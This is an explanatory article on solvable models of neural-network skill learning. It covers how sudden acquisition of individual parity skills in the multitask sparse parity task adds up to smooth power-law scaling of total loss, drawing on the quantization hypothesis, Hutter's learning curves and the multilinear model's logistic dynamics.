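# Solvable models of skill learning: sudden single skills, smooth total loss

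## What is the puzzle, and what is the multitask sparse parity problem?

Solvable models of skill learning are small mathematical models of how a neural network acquires separate abilities during training. "Solvable" means that researchers can write exact formulas for the model's progress without having to simulate it. The models address a mismatch in how large networks improve. Average error falls along a smooth curve that engineers can extrapolate with some confidence, but particular abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, may be almost absent across a wide range of network sizes and then appear within a narrow one.

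A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the function's outputs are on average. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Measured in bits, the loss is 1 if that probability was one half, 3 if it was one eighth, and 0 if the model was certain of the right token. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. At each step, a program computes whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers it. Training takes thousands or millions of these steps, usually with a new batch of examples each time.

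### Smooth loss, sudden abilities

A quantity L follows a power law in x when L = c · x^(−β) for some constants c and β. The constant β is called the exponent. Multiplying x by ten multiplies L by 10^(−β), whatever the starting value of x. Taking logarithms gives log L = log c − β log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope −β on a plot with logarithmic axes. A scaling law is an empirical relation of this kind between a network's loss and its training time, amount of data, size or amount of computation.

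Such lines fit trained networks closely. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reviews measurements in which the loss of language models stayed close to a straight line over several orders of magnitude, with dozens of data points and only tiny deviations. Exponents for language models tend to be small. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an exponent of about 0.083 for loss against parameter count across six models of the Pythia family, a set of open language models. The fit leaves out a seventh model, the largest, which broke the trend. With an exponent of 0.083, a model ten times as large has a loss only 17% lower, and halving the loss takes a model more than 4,000 times as large. The line cannot go on forever, because text is partly unpredictable, which sets a floor on the loss.

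Emergence is the sudden appearance of an ability as training time, data or model size grows. The standard example comes from GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% for the 13-billion-parameter version and 80% for the 175-billion-parameter version. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

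The word "sudden" needs some care. Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the jumps are an artefact of the metric used to score the models. The early plots also had very few points. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that with five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth S-shaped curve looks like a break. The paper measured many more models on four tasks with a reputation for emergence and found smooth S-curves. So the sensible reading of emergence is a rise that is steep compared with the long flat stretch before it, which is also the shape that the solvable models produce.

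Ganguli and colleagues offer an intuition for how a network can learn single skills suddenly while its total loss falls smoothly. Any one task is a tiny slice of everything a language model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves, much as daily weather is less predictable than a seasonal average. This intuition does not explain why the average should follow a power law in particular, or when a given ability should appear. Explaining these things requires a case in which the individual tasks are known exactly, which Michaud and colleagues built.

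### Sparse parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if the number is even. In the sparse parity task, the answer is the parity of the bits at a fixed set of m positions. The learner is not told which positions these are, and the other bits do not affect the answer.

Suppose the string is 10110100 and the hidden positions are 1, 4 and 6, so m = 3. The bits at those positions are all 1, and three is odd, so the answer is 1. Changing the bit at position 4 to 0 leaves two ones, so the answer becomes 0. Changing the bit at position 2 does not affect the answer, because position 2 is not one of the hidden positions. The learner is given only strings and correct answers and has to work out the positions. This is hard even though the rule is short, because knowing any two of the three hidden bits still leaves the answer equally likely to be 0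 or 1.

### Many parities in one dataset

Multitask sparse parity combines many such rules in one dataset. Each input begins with control bits, one per task, and the only one set to 1 marks the task that applies. The task bits follow, drawn at random with zeros and ones equally likely. Each task has its own hidden set of m positions among the task bits, chosen at random when the dataset is created, and the sets may overlap.

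With three tasks and the same eight task bits as before, the same string can have different answers:

| Control bits | Task bits | Hidden positions | Bits found there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10110100 | 1, 4, 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 10110100 | 2, 3, 6 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 10110100 | 3, 5, 8 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

Each parity rule is one skill, a part of the problem that can be learned separately. A network that has learned only the first rule gets every example of task 1 right and does no better than chance on the other tasks.

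The last ingredient is how often each task occurs. Order the skills from most to least frequent and call the position k in that order the skill's rank. The share of examples that use skill k is then

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all skills and makes the shares add up to one. This is a power law again, now in rank. Frequencies of this type are often called Zipfian, after the linguist George Zipf, who found that a word's frequency in a text is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The number α is positive and fixes how fast the frequencies drop. Writing the exponent as α+1 has a practical reason: with any positive α the sum Z stays finite even for an endless list of skills.

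One setting in the literature has five skills and α = 0.6, so the skills' shares of the data are about 59%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 5%. Michaud and colleagues' main experiment used 500 tasks with α = 0.4, 100 task bits and m = 3. The most common task made up about a third of the data, and the rarest appeared roughly once in 17,000 examples. Each training batch held 20,000 examples, so the rarest task appeared about once per step.

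### Splitting the loss by skill

Every example in this dataset belongs to exactly one task, and so the total loss splits neatly. Let L_k be the skill loss, the average loss on examples of skill k alone. Sort all the examples into piles by their control bit. The overall average is the average of the piles, each weighted by its size, and the size of pile k as a share of the data is p_k. Hence

L = p_1 L_1 + p_2 L_2 + p_3 L_3 + …,

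with one term for each skill. Nearly every later result about these models starts from this sum.

The formula is an identity that holds for any network before, during and after training. It applies both to the cross-entropy loss (the logarithmic loss described above) that Michaud and colleagues used and to the squared error in the second founding paper, *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024). The formula does not imply that a network learns the skills independently of each other. An ordinary network uses the same parameters for all tasks, so progress on one could help or disturb another. Independence is a further assumption that needs its own evidence.

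A sudden drop in one skill's loss can be hard to see in the sum. Suppose a network has learned none of the five skills in the α = 0.6 example, has the same loss on each, and then masters them one at a time in order of frequency. The total loss falls to 41% of its starting value after the first skill, then to 21%, 11%, 5% and finally zero. These steps are easy to see. In the 500-task dataset, mastering the rarest skill also takes its loss, L_500, from its maximum to zero, but the total changes by only about 0.006% of its starting value, which is too little to notice.

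Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on the 500-task dataset and recorded the loss on each task separately. Each task's loss stayed on a plateau and then fell, at different times for different tasks, while the mean loss over all tasks fell smoothly. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. The results were similar when they varied the amount of data or the width of the network, and each task had a rough threshold below which the network failed to learn it. The toy dataset thus reproduces both halves of the puzzle in a network small enough to train on one graphics processor in a few hours.

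### Why a toy task is a useful stand-in

Nobody has a list of the skills needed to predict natural text well, or knows how often each is needed. In multitask sparse parity, the experimenter chooses the skills, so their number, order and frequencies are known before training starts. Each input tests only one skill. The tasks are also alike in difficulty, since each depends on the same number of hidden positions among the same number of task bits. If the network learns one task later than another, the most likely reason is a difference in frequency.

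These properties also make the task useful for other purposes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which studies how many distinct features a network packs into its neurons, uses a small version with three tasks of four bits each, because the data's true structure limits how many meaningful features there can be.

The skills separate neatly because the dataset was designed that way. Michaud and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept that sudden single skills can add up to a smooth total loss when the data have this structure. Language may not have it, because predicting one word may draw on grammar, a remembered fact and the tone of the conversation at once, and then the example doesn't belong to a single skill. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units.

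### The two papers and their letters

Michaud and colleagues at MIT contributed the dataset and a general hypothesis. They suppose that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta by analogy with Planck's quanta of energy. Under this hypothesis, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, it acquires the most useful quanta first, and the frequencies with which the quanta are used follow a power law. They derive scaling laws from these assumptions. However, they postulate the all-or-nothing acquisition, and their derivation does not use the equations of gradient descent.

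Nam and colleagues, mostly at Oxford, set out to supply that missing link. They represent each skill as a mathematical function, give each function an adjustable strength that is the product of two trained numbers, and solve the training equations exactly. The solution gives an S-shaped learning curve for each skill under gradient descent, and scaling laws with constant factors as well as exponents. They also tested the model against a real two-layer network trained on five parity tasks. After they fitted one number to the learning of a single skill, the model predicted when the remaining skills would appear. The solvable model has the correct parity functions from the start and only has to increase their strengths, whereas a real network must first learn the functions. The fitted number accounts for this difference.

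Later work on language models uses the quanta hypothesis. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) credits it with explaining how abilities can appear suddenly while total loss falls smoothly. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula for how loss depends jointly on model size and the amount of distinct text.

The same symbol can mean different things in the two papers. We follow the notation of Nam and colleagues, where k is the rank of a skill, m the number of hidden positions, n_b the number of task bits, n_s the number of skills, T the training time in steps and S the size of the correct output. The two papers compare as follows.

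| Quantity | Nam and colleagues | Michaud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of a skill | k | i in the parity task, k in the theory |
| Hidden positions per task | m | k |
| Task bits | n_b | n |
| Number of skills | n_s | n_tasks |
| Exponent of skill frequency | α+1 | α+1 |
| Training time in steps | T | S |
| Correct answers | S for even, −S for odd | 0 for even, 1 for odd |

The symbol N also has more than one meaning. Michaud and colleagues use it for the number of parameters in a network, while Nam and colleagues use it for the number of skill functions in their solvable model and for the width of the hidden layer in the trained network. The two papers define α the same way, but not every paper follows them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which includes experiments on the same task, defines the frequency of skill i as proportional to i^(−α), so α = 1.4 there corresponds to α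 = 0.4 in the two founding papers.

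## How can many sudden steps add up to a smooth power law?

The total loss is a sum of skill losses weighted by frequency, so it can be calculated from which skills a network has learned. The power law comes from the frequencies. The network learns common skills first, and each lowers the loss a lot. It then learns many rarer skills, each of which lowers the loss a little less than the one before.

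### Features that a learner needs to see only once

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021), from DeepMind, presented the simplest version of the argument two years before the parity dataset. Each example in its data shows one feature, such as a word, and that feature alone determines the correct label. The learner is a lookup table that stores the label of each feature in its training examples, so it makes an error only when a feature is new. Each feature corresponds to a skill, and one example is enough to learn it.

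If feature k has frequency p_k, the chance that it is missing from D examples is (1 − p_k)^D, and the chance that the next example shows it is p_k. Multiplying the two and adding over all features gives the expected error:

E(D) = p_1(1 − p_1)^D + p_2(1 − p_2)^D + p_3(1 − p_3)^D + …

Hutter points out that this is also the chance that a biologist's next specimen belongs to a species new to the collection.

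The shape of the error curve depends on how common each feature is. If m features are equally common, the error after D examples is (1 − 1/m)^D, or about e^(−D/m). With ten features, the error is 35% after ten examples and 0.5% after fifty. This decay is exponential, so on logarithmic axes the curve bends downward more and more steeply, whereas a power law would be a straight line.

Suppose the frequency p_k of the feature at rank k falls as k^(−(α+1)). After D examples, the learner has probably met the features with frequencies well above 1/D and probably not those with frequencies well below it. The frequency is about 1/D at a rank proportional to D^(1/(α+1)). The error is roughly the combined frequency of all features past that rank. The combined frequency past rank k falls as k^(−α), so the error falls as D^(−β) with β = α/(α+1). This gives β = 0.5 for α = 1 and β = 0.091 for α = 0.1.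 Hutter fitted power laws to the error curves for both cases and got exponents close to these.

When a learner estimates a fixed number of quantities more and more precisely, its error usually falls as D^(−1/2) or D^(−1). But measured exponents for large networks tend to be below 1/2, which Hutter's formula allows whenever α is below 1. Hutter conjectured that such small exponents can be explained only if the data has unbounded complexity, so that there is always something left to learn.

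A power-law learning curve is weak evidence for power-law frequencies. Hutter also tried frequencies that fall exponentially with rank, and the error still followed a power law, with exponent 1. The small size of the measured exponents does point towards Zipfian data, but only if the toy model has some bearing on real networks. Hutter tested the model on the first 20,469 words of a book. The power law fitted reasonably well at moderate sample sizes. At larger ones the error fell faster, because the book's vocabulary is finite and the learner eventually runs out of new words.

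Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning and did not know whether the relation between the two exponents holds outside it. The model also does not include network size or training length.

### Quanta in a fixed order

Michaud and colleagues kept the idea of a long list of discrete things to learn and dropped the lookup table. Their Quantization Hypothesis has three parts:

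1. Many natural prediction problems break down into a list of quanta, and a network's performance depends only on which of them it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which puts them in a natural order, the Q Sequence. An optimally trained network learns them in that order, so its performance depends only on how many it has learned.
3. The frequencies with which prediction uses the quanta follow a power law.

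The model built on these hypotheses needs two more numbers. Let b be the average loss on examples that need a given quantum before the network has learned it, and a the average loss afterwards. Suppose for now that a and b are the same for every quantum. A network that has learned the first n quanta has the loss a on the share of the data that uses them and b on the rest, so

L_n = a(p_1 + … + p_n) + b(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

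The last bracket is the share of the data that still needs an unlearned quantum. For large n, the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k above n is close to the area under the same curve from n to infinity, and that area is n^(−α)/α. Hence

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) · n^(−α) / (αZ),

where Z is again the constant that makes the frequencies add up to one. The loss approaches its floor a as a power law in the number of quanta, with exponent α. For α = 0.4 and an endless list, Z is about 3.1, and the formula leaves 32% of the removable loss after 10 quanta, 13% after 100 and 5% after 1,000.

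The floor a need not be zero. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts the model to study how a language model's expressive power affects its scaling, and requires only that the language model predict the relevant tokens with lower loss once it has learned a task.

The derivation requires that each example depend on at most one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such examples monogenic, after traits such as cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene. An example is polygenic if several quanta affect the prediction. In multitask sparse parity, every example is monogenic because the control bits pick out one rule. With polygenic examples, the data can't be divided into separate groups, one per quantum, so the formula for L_n does not follow.

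### Why the steps disappear from view

The power law in n is made entirely of jumps, and their size follows from the same formulas. Learning skill k lowers the total loss by (b − a)p_k. Just before that, the loss still to be removed is about (b − a)k^(−α)/(αZ), so skill k removes a fraction of about α/k of it. With α = 0.4, that is 4% for the tenth skill, 0.4% for the hundredth and 0.04% for the thousandth.

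On logarithmic axes, a plot of the loss against n is a staircase. The horizontal distance from skill k to skill k+1 is log(k+1) − log k, or about 1/k, and the drop is about α/k. The average slope therefore stays at about −α as the steps become too small to see. In a trained network the steps are also blurred, because each skill takes time to learn and the loss on one skill may still be falling when the loss on the next begins to fall.

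These figures are for an infinite list of skills. If the list stops at 500 skills, less loss remains at every point, and the hundredth skill removes about 0.8% of the remaining loss. The curve then drops below the straight line as the learner nears the end of the list, as Hutter's error curve did when the learner ran out of new words.

A step can stay visible in a test of one ability because the test does not average over the whole list of quanta. According to Michaud and colleagues, a benchmark score should jump suddenly if the questions depend on a single quantum, or on several close together in the Q Sequence, and climb gradually if the relevant quanta are scattered along the sequence. The model allows both patterns, so the hypothesis is hard to refute from benchmark scores alone.

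### From the number of skills to parameters, data and steps

Nobody can measure n directly in a language model, so the law in n has to be converted into a law in something measurable. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) obtains the same exponential and power-law curves for a learner that masters situations one by one. It warns that calling a curve "exponential" or "power-law" means nothing without naming the quantity on the horizontal axis. Michaud and colleagues consider three such quantities, and each needs its own assumption about how much of it a skill requires.

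Suppose each quantum takes up C parameters. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, so n is proportional to N and the loss above its floor falls as N^(−α).

Suppose the network learns a quantum once the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. Among D examples, about D·p_k use quantum k. The last quantum learned, n, satisfies D·p_n = τ, and since p_n is proportional to n^(−(α+1)), n grows as (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). The loss above its floor falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), the exponent that Hutter found. His model is the case τ = 1, which gives a noisy curve because a feature expected to appear once is still missing 37% of the time. With τ = 100, the number of examples varies by only about 10% around its average, so chance has much less influence on which quanta the network learns.

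*Steps.* When every batch is new, training on more data also means taking more steps. Suppose the time to learn quantum k is proportional to 1/p_k, and the first quantum takes T_1 steps. Quantum n then takes T_1·n^(α+1) steps, so after T steps the network has learned (T/T_1)^(1/(α+1)) quanta. The loss exponent is again α/(α+1).

For α = 0.4, the exponents are 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data and steps. Ten times as many parameters make room for ten times as many skills and cut the removable loss to 40% of its previous value. Ten times as much data, or ten times as many steps, adds only enough to learn about five times as many skills and cuts the removable loss to 52%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* explains that the data exponent is smaller because every skill needs the same number of parameters, but a rarer skill needs a larger dataset before it has appeared τ times.

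The model thus relates the two exponents without using the unknown α. If the exponent for parameters is α_N, the exponent for data should be α_N/(α_N + 1). Michaud and colleagues compared this prediction with exponents from earlier studies of real networks and found the evidence too messy to tell whether it holds.

In this model each resource sets its own limit, and the network learns as many quanta as the tightest limit allows. But larger real networks learn more from the same data, so engineers can trade parameters against data. Michaud and colleagues list this mismatch among the limitations of their model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* uses both resources to determine a single number of learned skills, but offers its joint formula as a smooth interpolation between the two limits. *Effective Frontiers* (2026), which proposes a unified theory of scaling laws, says that accounts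 based on discrete skills have not yet formally combined the limits from capacity, data coverage and optimisation.

### If some skills are worth more than others

So far, learning each quantum has reduced the loss by the same amount, b − a, on the examples that use it. Michaud and colleagues work out two other cases in an appendix. In both, the network starts out unable to use context and predicts tokens only by how common they are. Its loss on examples of quantum k is then −log p_k, which is larger for rarer quanta.

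If learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the right token by a fixed factor, the gain is the logarithm of that factor for every quantum, and the loss is again an exact power law plus a constant. If learning a quantum instead reduces the loss on its examples to zero, rare quanta bring larger gains than common ones, and the loss is n^(−α) multiplied by a factor that grows with log n.

Michaud and colleagues say that for very large n the logarithm can be ignored, but their formula approaches a pure power law slowly. For α = 0.4, its local slope is about 0.27 at 100 quanta and 0.32 at 10,000, compared with 0.4 throughout for the pure power law. A straight line would fit such a curve well but underestimate α by a fifth to a third.

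If the gain per use in the same sum fell with rank as k^(−δ), for some positive δ, the exponent of the loss would be α + δ. The slope of a loss curve therefore measures how quickly the total benefit of successive skills declines, and inferring the skills' frequencies from it requires an assumption about the gains.

### The 500-task experiment

The multitask parity dataset meets two of the conditions by construction, since its examples are monogenic and its task frequencies follow a power law. The networks that Michaud and colleagues trained on it learned the tasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency. The assumptions about the resources needed to learn each task remain to be checked. The networks had a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Michaud and colleagues trained them for up to 200,000 steps with Adam, a common variant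 of gradient descent.

They varied one resource at a time. For parameters, they trained networks with 10 to 500 hidden units on a fresh batch at every step. For steps, they followed the loss within a single run. For data, they trained a sufficiently wide network on repeated passes over a fixed set of 10,000 to 5 million examples, and recorded performance at the point where the mean loss on new examples was lowest, which is known as early stopping.

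The mean loss looked like a power law in all three cases, even though the loss on single tasks changed abruptly. The curves for network width were noisier than those for data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the random starting values of the parameters influence which tasks a network learns. In the data experiments, they used the same random seed and network size for every run, which removes that source of variation.

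The slopes agreed less well. Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment for several values of α and compared the results with the formulas:

| Resource | Predicted exponent | Value for α = 0.4 | What the networks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | α | 0.40 | Below the prediction for small α, above it for large α |
| Training examples | α/(α+1) | 0.29 | Well above the prediction for small α |
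| Training steps | α/(α+1) | 0.29 | About 0.45, and above the prediction throughout |

For training steps, they traced the discrepancy to the learning times. They counted a task as learned once its loss fell below 0.1 bits, and found that the time this took was proportional to p_k^(−0.81), rather than the model's p_k^(−1). The rarest of the 500 tasks is about 6,000 times less frequent than the most common one. Under the model it should take about 6,000 times as long to learn, but under the fitted relation it takes only about 1,150 times as long.

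With this correction, learning times scale as p_k^(−0.81) and the predicted exponent rises from 0.29 to about 0.35, still short of 0.45. Having only 500 tasks probably explains some of the remaining gap, since the loss must fall faster than a power law as the network nears the last one.

For data, Michaud and colleagues attribute the mismatch in the loss exponent to early stopping. When a network's mean loss was lowest, it had not yet learned some tasks that it learned later. When they counted those tasks too, the number of tasks learned grew roughly as D^(1/(α+1)), as the model predicts. The model's prediction for the number of tasks therefore held up better than its prediction for the loss exponent. For parameters, they only guess that width affects both how well training works and how much a network can store.

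The experiment thus supports the mechanism more firmly than it supports the model's numerical predictions. A forecast of the loss from the task frequencies alone would have been noticeably off, even on data that the experimenters designed to fit the model.

### What the argument takes for granted

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the hypothesis typically treats skills as independent and additive, and leaves open how they depend on one another or combine. Michaud and colleagues concede that a graph of dependencies might describe skills better than a single ordered list. If a rare skill is a prerequisite for a common one, frequency no longer determines the order in which they are learned.

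The rest concern training, and the argument derives none of them. It assumes all-or-nothing learning, so it cannot explain why the loss on a parity task stays flat and then falls. It derives the order of learning by assuming that training is optimal, which ordinary gradient descent need not be. Michaud and colleagues reason that a rarer quantum contributes a smaller gradient (the quantity that determines which way gradient descent moves each parameter), so learning times may also follow a power law. The formulas take both the expected exponent of 1 and the measured 0.81 as inputs. Deriving either one requires a model in which gradient descent builds up a skill of known frequency step by step.

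## Why does the learning curve of a single skill have an S shape?

Nam and colleagues provide a model of this kind, which they call multilinear because its output depends linearly on each trained weight when the others stay fixed. The parity rules are built in, which makes the training problem small enough to solve by hand.

### A model with the skills built in

Let g_k be the right answer on examples of skill k, which is +1 if the bits at that skill's hidden positions contain an even number of ones and −1 if the number is odd. When the control bits select a different skill, g_k is 0. For example, the string 10110100 with control bits 100 has three ones at skill 1's hidden positions, so g_1 = −1, while g_2 and g_3 are 0. At most one skill function is nonzero on any example, so the product of two different ones is always 0. Functions whose product averages to zero are called orthogonal.

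The correct output is S(g_1 + g_2 + …), with one term for each skill. The model's output is

f = a_1 b_1 g_1 + a_2 b_2 g_2 + … + a_N b_N g_N,

where the a_k and b_k are the trained weights and the sum covers the N most frequent skills. The skill strength R_k is the average of f times g_k over the examples of skill k. On those examples f is a_k b_k g_k, and g_k squared is 1, so R_k = a_k b_k. The skill is fully learned when this product equals S.

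Nam and colleagues use half the squared error as the loss. On an example of skill k the error is (S − a_k b_k) g_k, so the skill loss is L_k = ½(S − R_k)². Weighting by frequency gives the total:

L = ½ p_1 (S − R_1)² + ½ p_2 (S − R_2)² + …

Each pair of weights appears in only one term, so here the skills are independent by design. (With a finite training set, p_k becomes the share of skill k in that set.)

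### From the gradients to the logistic curve

Nam and colleagues train the model by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, in which the weights change continuously. The learning rate η sets how fast they move. Each weight moves against the slope of the loss, so

da_k/dT = η p_k b_k (S − a_k b_k) and db_k/dT = η p_k a_k (S − a_k b_k).

The product rule turns these into an equation for the strength:

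dR_k/dT = η p_k (a_k² + b_k²)(S − R_k).

Suppose the two weights start equal and positive. Their equations are then identical, so they stay equal, and a_k² and b_k² both equal R_k. This leaves

dR_k/dT = 2η p_k R_k (S − R_k).

The easiest way to solve it is to follow the ratio R_k/(S − R_k), which compares the part of the skill already learned with the part still missing. The equation implies that this ratio grows exponentially at the constant rate 2ηp_kS. Solving for R_k gives

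R_k(T)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) · e^(−2ηp_kST)).

This is the logistic curve, which biologists also use for a population growing towards a fixed limit. If time is measured in units of 1/(2ηp_kS), the time in which the ratio grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), a skill that starts at a millionth of S has 0.015% of its final strength after 5 units, 2% after 10, 55% after 14 and 98% after 18. The skill loss stays almost flat and then drops. It has fallen by a tenth when the strength reaches 5%, and by three quarters when the strength reaches 50%.

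### Why a product of two weights starts slowly

A small change in a_k changes the output by that amount times b_k. If b_k is a thousandth, adjusting a_k barely affects the output, so the gradient on a_k is tiny. Likewise, the gradient on b_k is tiny when a_k is small. But both weights still grow a little, and growth in either one increases the other's gradient. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this mutual amplification the dynamical feedback principle in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*.

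Growth is fastest when R_k is half of S. A skill that starts at a millionth of S grows 250,000 times faster at that point than at the beginning. After that, the gradient shrinks along with the remaining error, S − R_k, so the curve flattens at the top.

Now replace the product a_k b_k with a single weight w_k that starts at zero. Its equation is dw_k/dT = ηp_k(S − w_k), and its solution is

R_k(T) = S(1 − e^(−ηp_kT)).

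This curve rises fastest at the start and then levels off, with no initial delay. It reaches 5% strength in less than 2% of the time it takes to reach 95%. For the two-weight skill in the example above, that share is 65%.

The difference is even larger when several skills train together. With α = 0.6, skill 2 is about a third as frequent as skill 1. When skill 1 reaches 95% of its final strength in the one-weight model, skill 2 is already at 63%. In the two-weight model, with both skills starting at a millionth of S, skill 2 is at 0.025% at that point. Nam and colleagues show that the one-weight model still yields the same scaling laws for the summed loss. So the power law does not need the S shape, but the S shape makes each skill seem to appear suddenly during training.

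The delay also depends on where the weights start. If both are zero, both gradients are zero and the skill never grows. If one weight starts large and the other near zero, the large one hardly moves, and the small one follows almost the same exponential curve as a single weight would. The S shape therefore requires two weights that both start small.

### The same curve in deep linear networks

The equation predates the parity dataset. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived it in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* for linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. A stack of such layers can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but it learns differently because the weights of successive layers multiply each other.

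Saxe and colleagues split the correlations between inputs and correct outputs into modes. A mode pairs a pattern across inputs with a pattern across outputs, and the number s is the strength of the pairing. A later paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), gives an example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode separates the animals from the plants, and weaker modes separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower.

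If the inputs are uncorrelated and the modes start out separate, the network's strength u on each mode obeys

τ du/dT = 2u(s − u),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. This is the multilinear equation with s in place of S and 1/τ in place of ηp_k. A strong mode therefore ends up larger and also grows faster, which is why the network learns to tell animals from plants before it learns to tell birds from fish. In the multilinear model every skill has the same final strength S, and only frequency sets the order. Nam, Lee and colleagues cover both cases with a single rule: the speed is proportional to the correlation between a feature and the correct output, which is s for a mode and p_kS for a parity skill.

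Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulated networks on a task with 32 inputs and 1,000 output features, generated from a five-level tree. When the weights start small and random, the modes compete at first. The formula leaves out this competition but was still a reasonable approximation, both for linear networks and for a network with tanh units, whose output flattens out for large inputs. They warned that the match with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task, and that their solutions should become less accurate once a network leaves the nearly linear range it occupies when its weights are small.

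A linear network fed raw random bits cannot learn the parity of three of them. No weighted sum of the bits correlates with that parity, so the network has no mode to learn. The multilinear model avoids this problem only because it does not have to find the parity functions.

### How long a skill takes

The logistic formula gives two useful times for each skill. Choose a small cut-off ε, such as 5%. The emergent time is when R_k/S first reaches ε:

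emergent time = ln[(S/R_k(0) − 1)/(1/ε − 1)] / (2ηp_kS).

The saturation time is how long the strength then takes to rise from ε to 1 − ε:

saturation time = ln(1/ε − 1) / (ηp_kS).

Both are proportional to 1/p_k, and hence to k^(α+1), if every skill starts at the same strength. Michaud and colleagues assumed that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k, and here the relation follows from gradient descent. They measured a weaker dependence, p_k^(−0.81), in networks trained with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. With Adam, a rarer skill's smaller gradients need not slow its learning proportionally, which may explain part of the difference.

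The time a skill takes to emerge depends much less on its initial strength than on its frequency. A skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to emerge. Starting a thousand times weaker, at a billionth of S instead of a millionth, lengthens this time by only 64%, because it depends on the logarithm of the starting strength. The starting strength does not affect the saturation time, so a smaller start gives a longer plateau followed by a rise of the same duration, which looks more abrupt in comparison. Saxe and colleagues note that the transition can be made arbitrarily sharp in this way.

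The wait depends logarithmically on the initial strength only for products of exactly two weights. For a product of three equal weights, the equation of Saxe and colleagues has u^(4/3) in place of u. The wait then grows as the inverse cube root of the initial strength, so starting a thousand times weaker makes the wait ten times as long.

### When each skill finishes before the next begins

Nam and colleagues call training stage-like if each skill saturates before the next one emerges, meaning that the saturation time of skill k is shorter than the gap between the emergent times of skills k and k+1. They state that this holds if the initial strength is small enough.

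How small depends on how many skills must satisfy the condition. The figures below use α = 0.6, an initial strength of a millionth of S and a cut-off of 5%. They are calculated from the two formulas and do not appear in the paper. The unit of time is the emergent time of skill 1.

| Skill | Emergent time | Saturation time | Gap to the next skill's emergence | Stage-like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 2.03 | Yes |
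| 2 | 3.03 | 1.64 | 2.77 | Yes |
| 3 | 5.80 | 3.14 | 3.39 | Yes, narrowly |
| 4 | 9.19 | 4.98 | 3.94 | No |
| 5 | 13.13 | 7.11 | 4.45 | No |

The condition holds for the first three skills and fails from the fourth on. Saturation times grow with rank k as k^1.6, but the gaps between successive skills grow only about as k^0.6, so higher-ranked skills overlap more. Skill 4 has reached 85% of its strength when skill 5 emerges, but skill 10 has reached only 24% when skill 11 emerges.

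A smaller initial strength postpones the failure only slowly, because each additional stage-like skill requires an initial strength about 40 times smaller. The first ten skills require roughly 10^(−17) of S and the first hundred about 10^(−160), so no initial strength is small enough for an endless list of skills.

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) proves that, in a simple linear model with products of two weights, modes are learned in distinct phases only if the initial values are exponentially small. The closer two neighbouring modes are in strength, the smaller the initial values must be. Neighbouring parity skills have the same problem, since the ratio of their frequencies falls from 3.0 between skills 1 and 2 to 1.16 between skills 10 and 11. With three or more weights in the product, the requirement becomes a power law instead of an exponential,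 so Gissin and colleagues expect deeper models to show clear stages at more realistic initial values.

Other work on linear networks finds the same stages as long as the modes are far enough apart. Each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that the network stays near each saddle for a time proportional to the logarithm of the inverse initial size, then moves to the next in a time that does not depend on that size. The formulas so far also leave out the noise from random batches. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) simulated that noise in a six-layer linear network, which still learned its five modes in order of strength but took longer to learn them.

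Learning skills in stages matters most when extending the multilinear model to real networks, whose skills share parameters. Nam and colleagues speculate that a network learns frequent skills so much faster than rare ones that the skills barely interact and behave as if independent. This is plausible for the five skills in their main experiments, but the argument is weaker for a long list, because neighbouring skills far down the frequency ranking grow at nearly the same time whether or not they interact.

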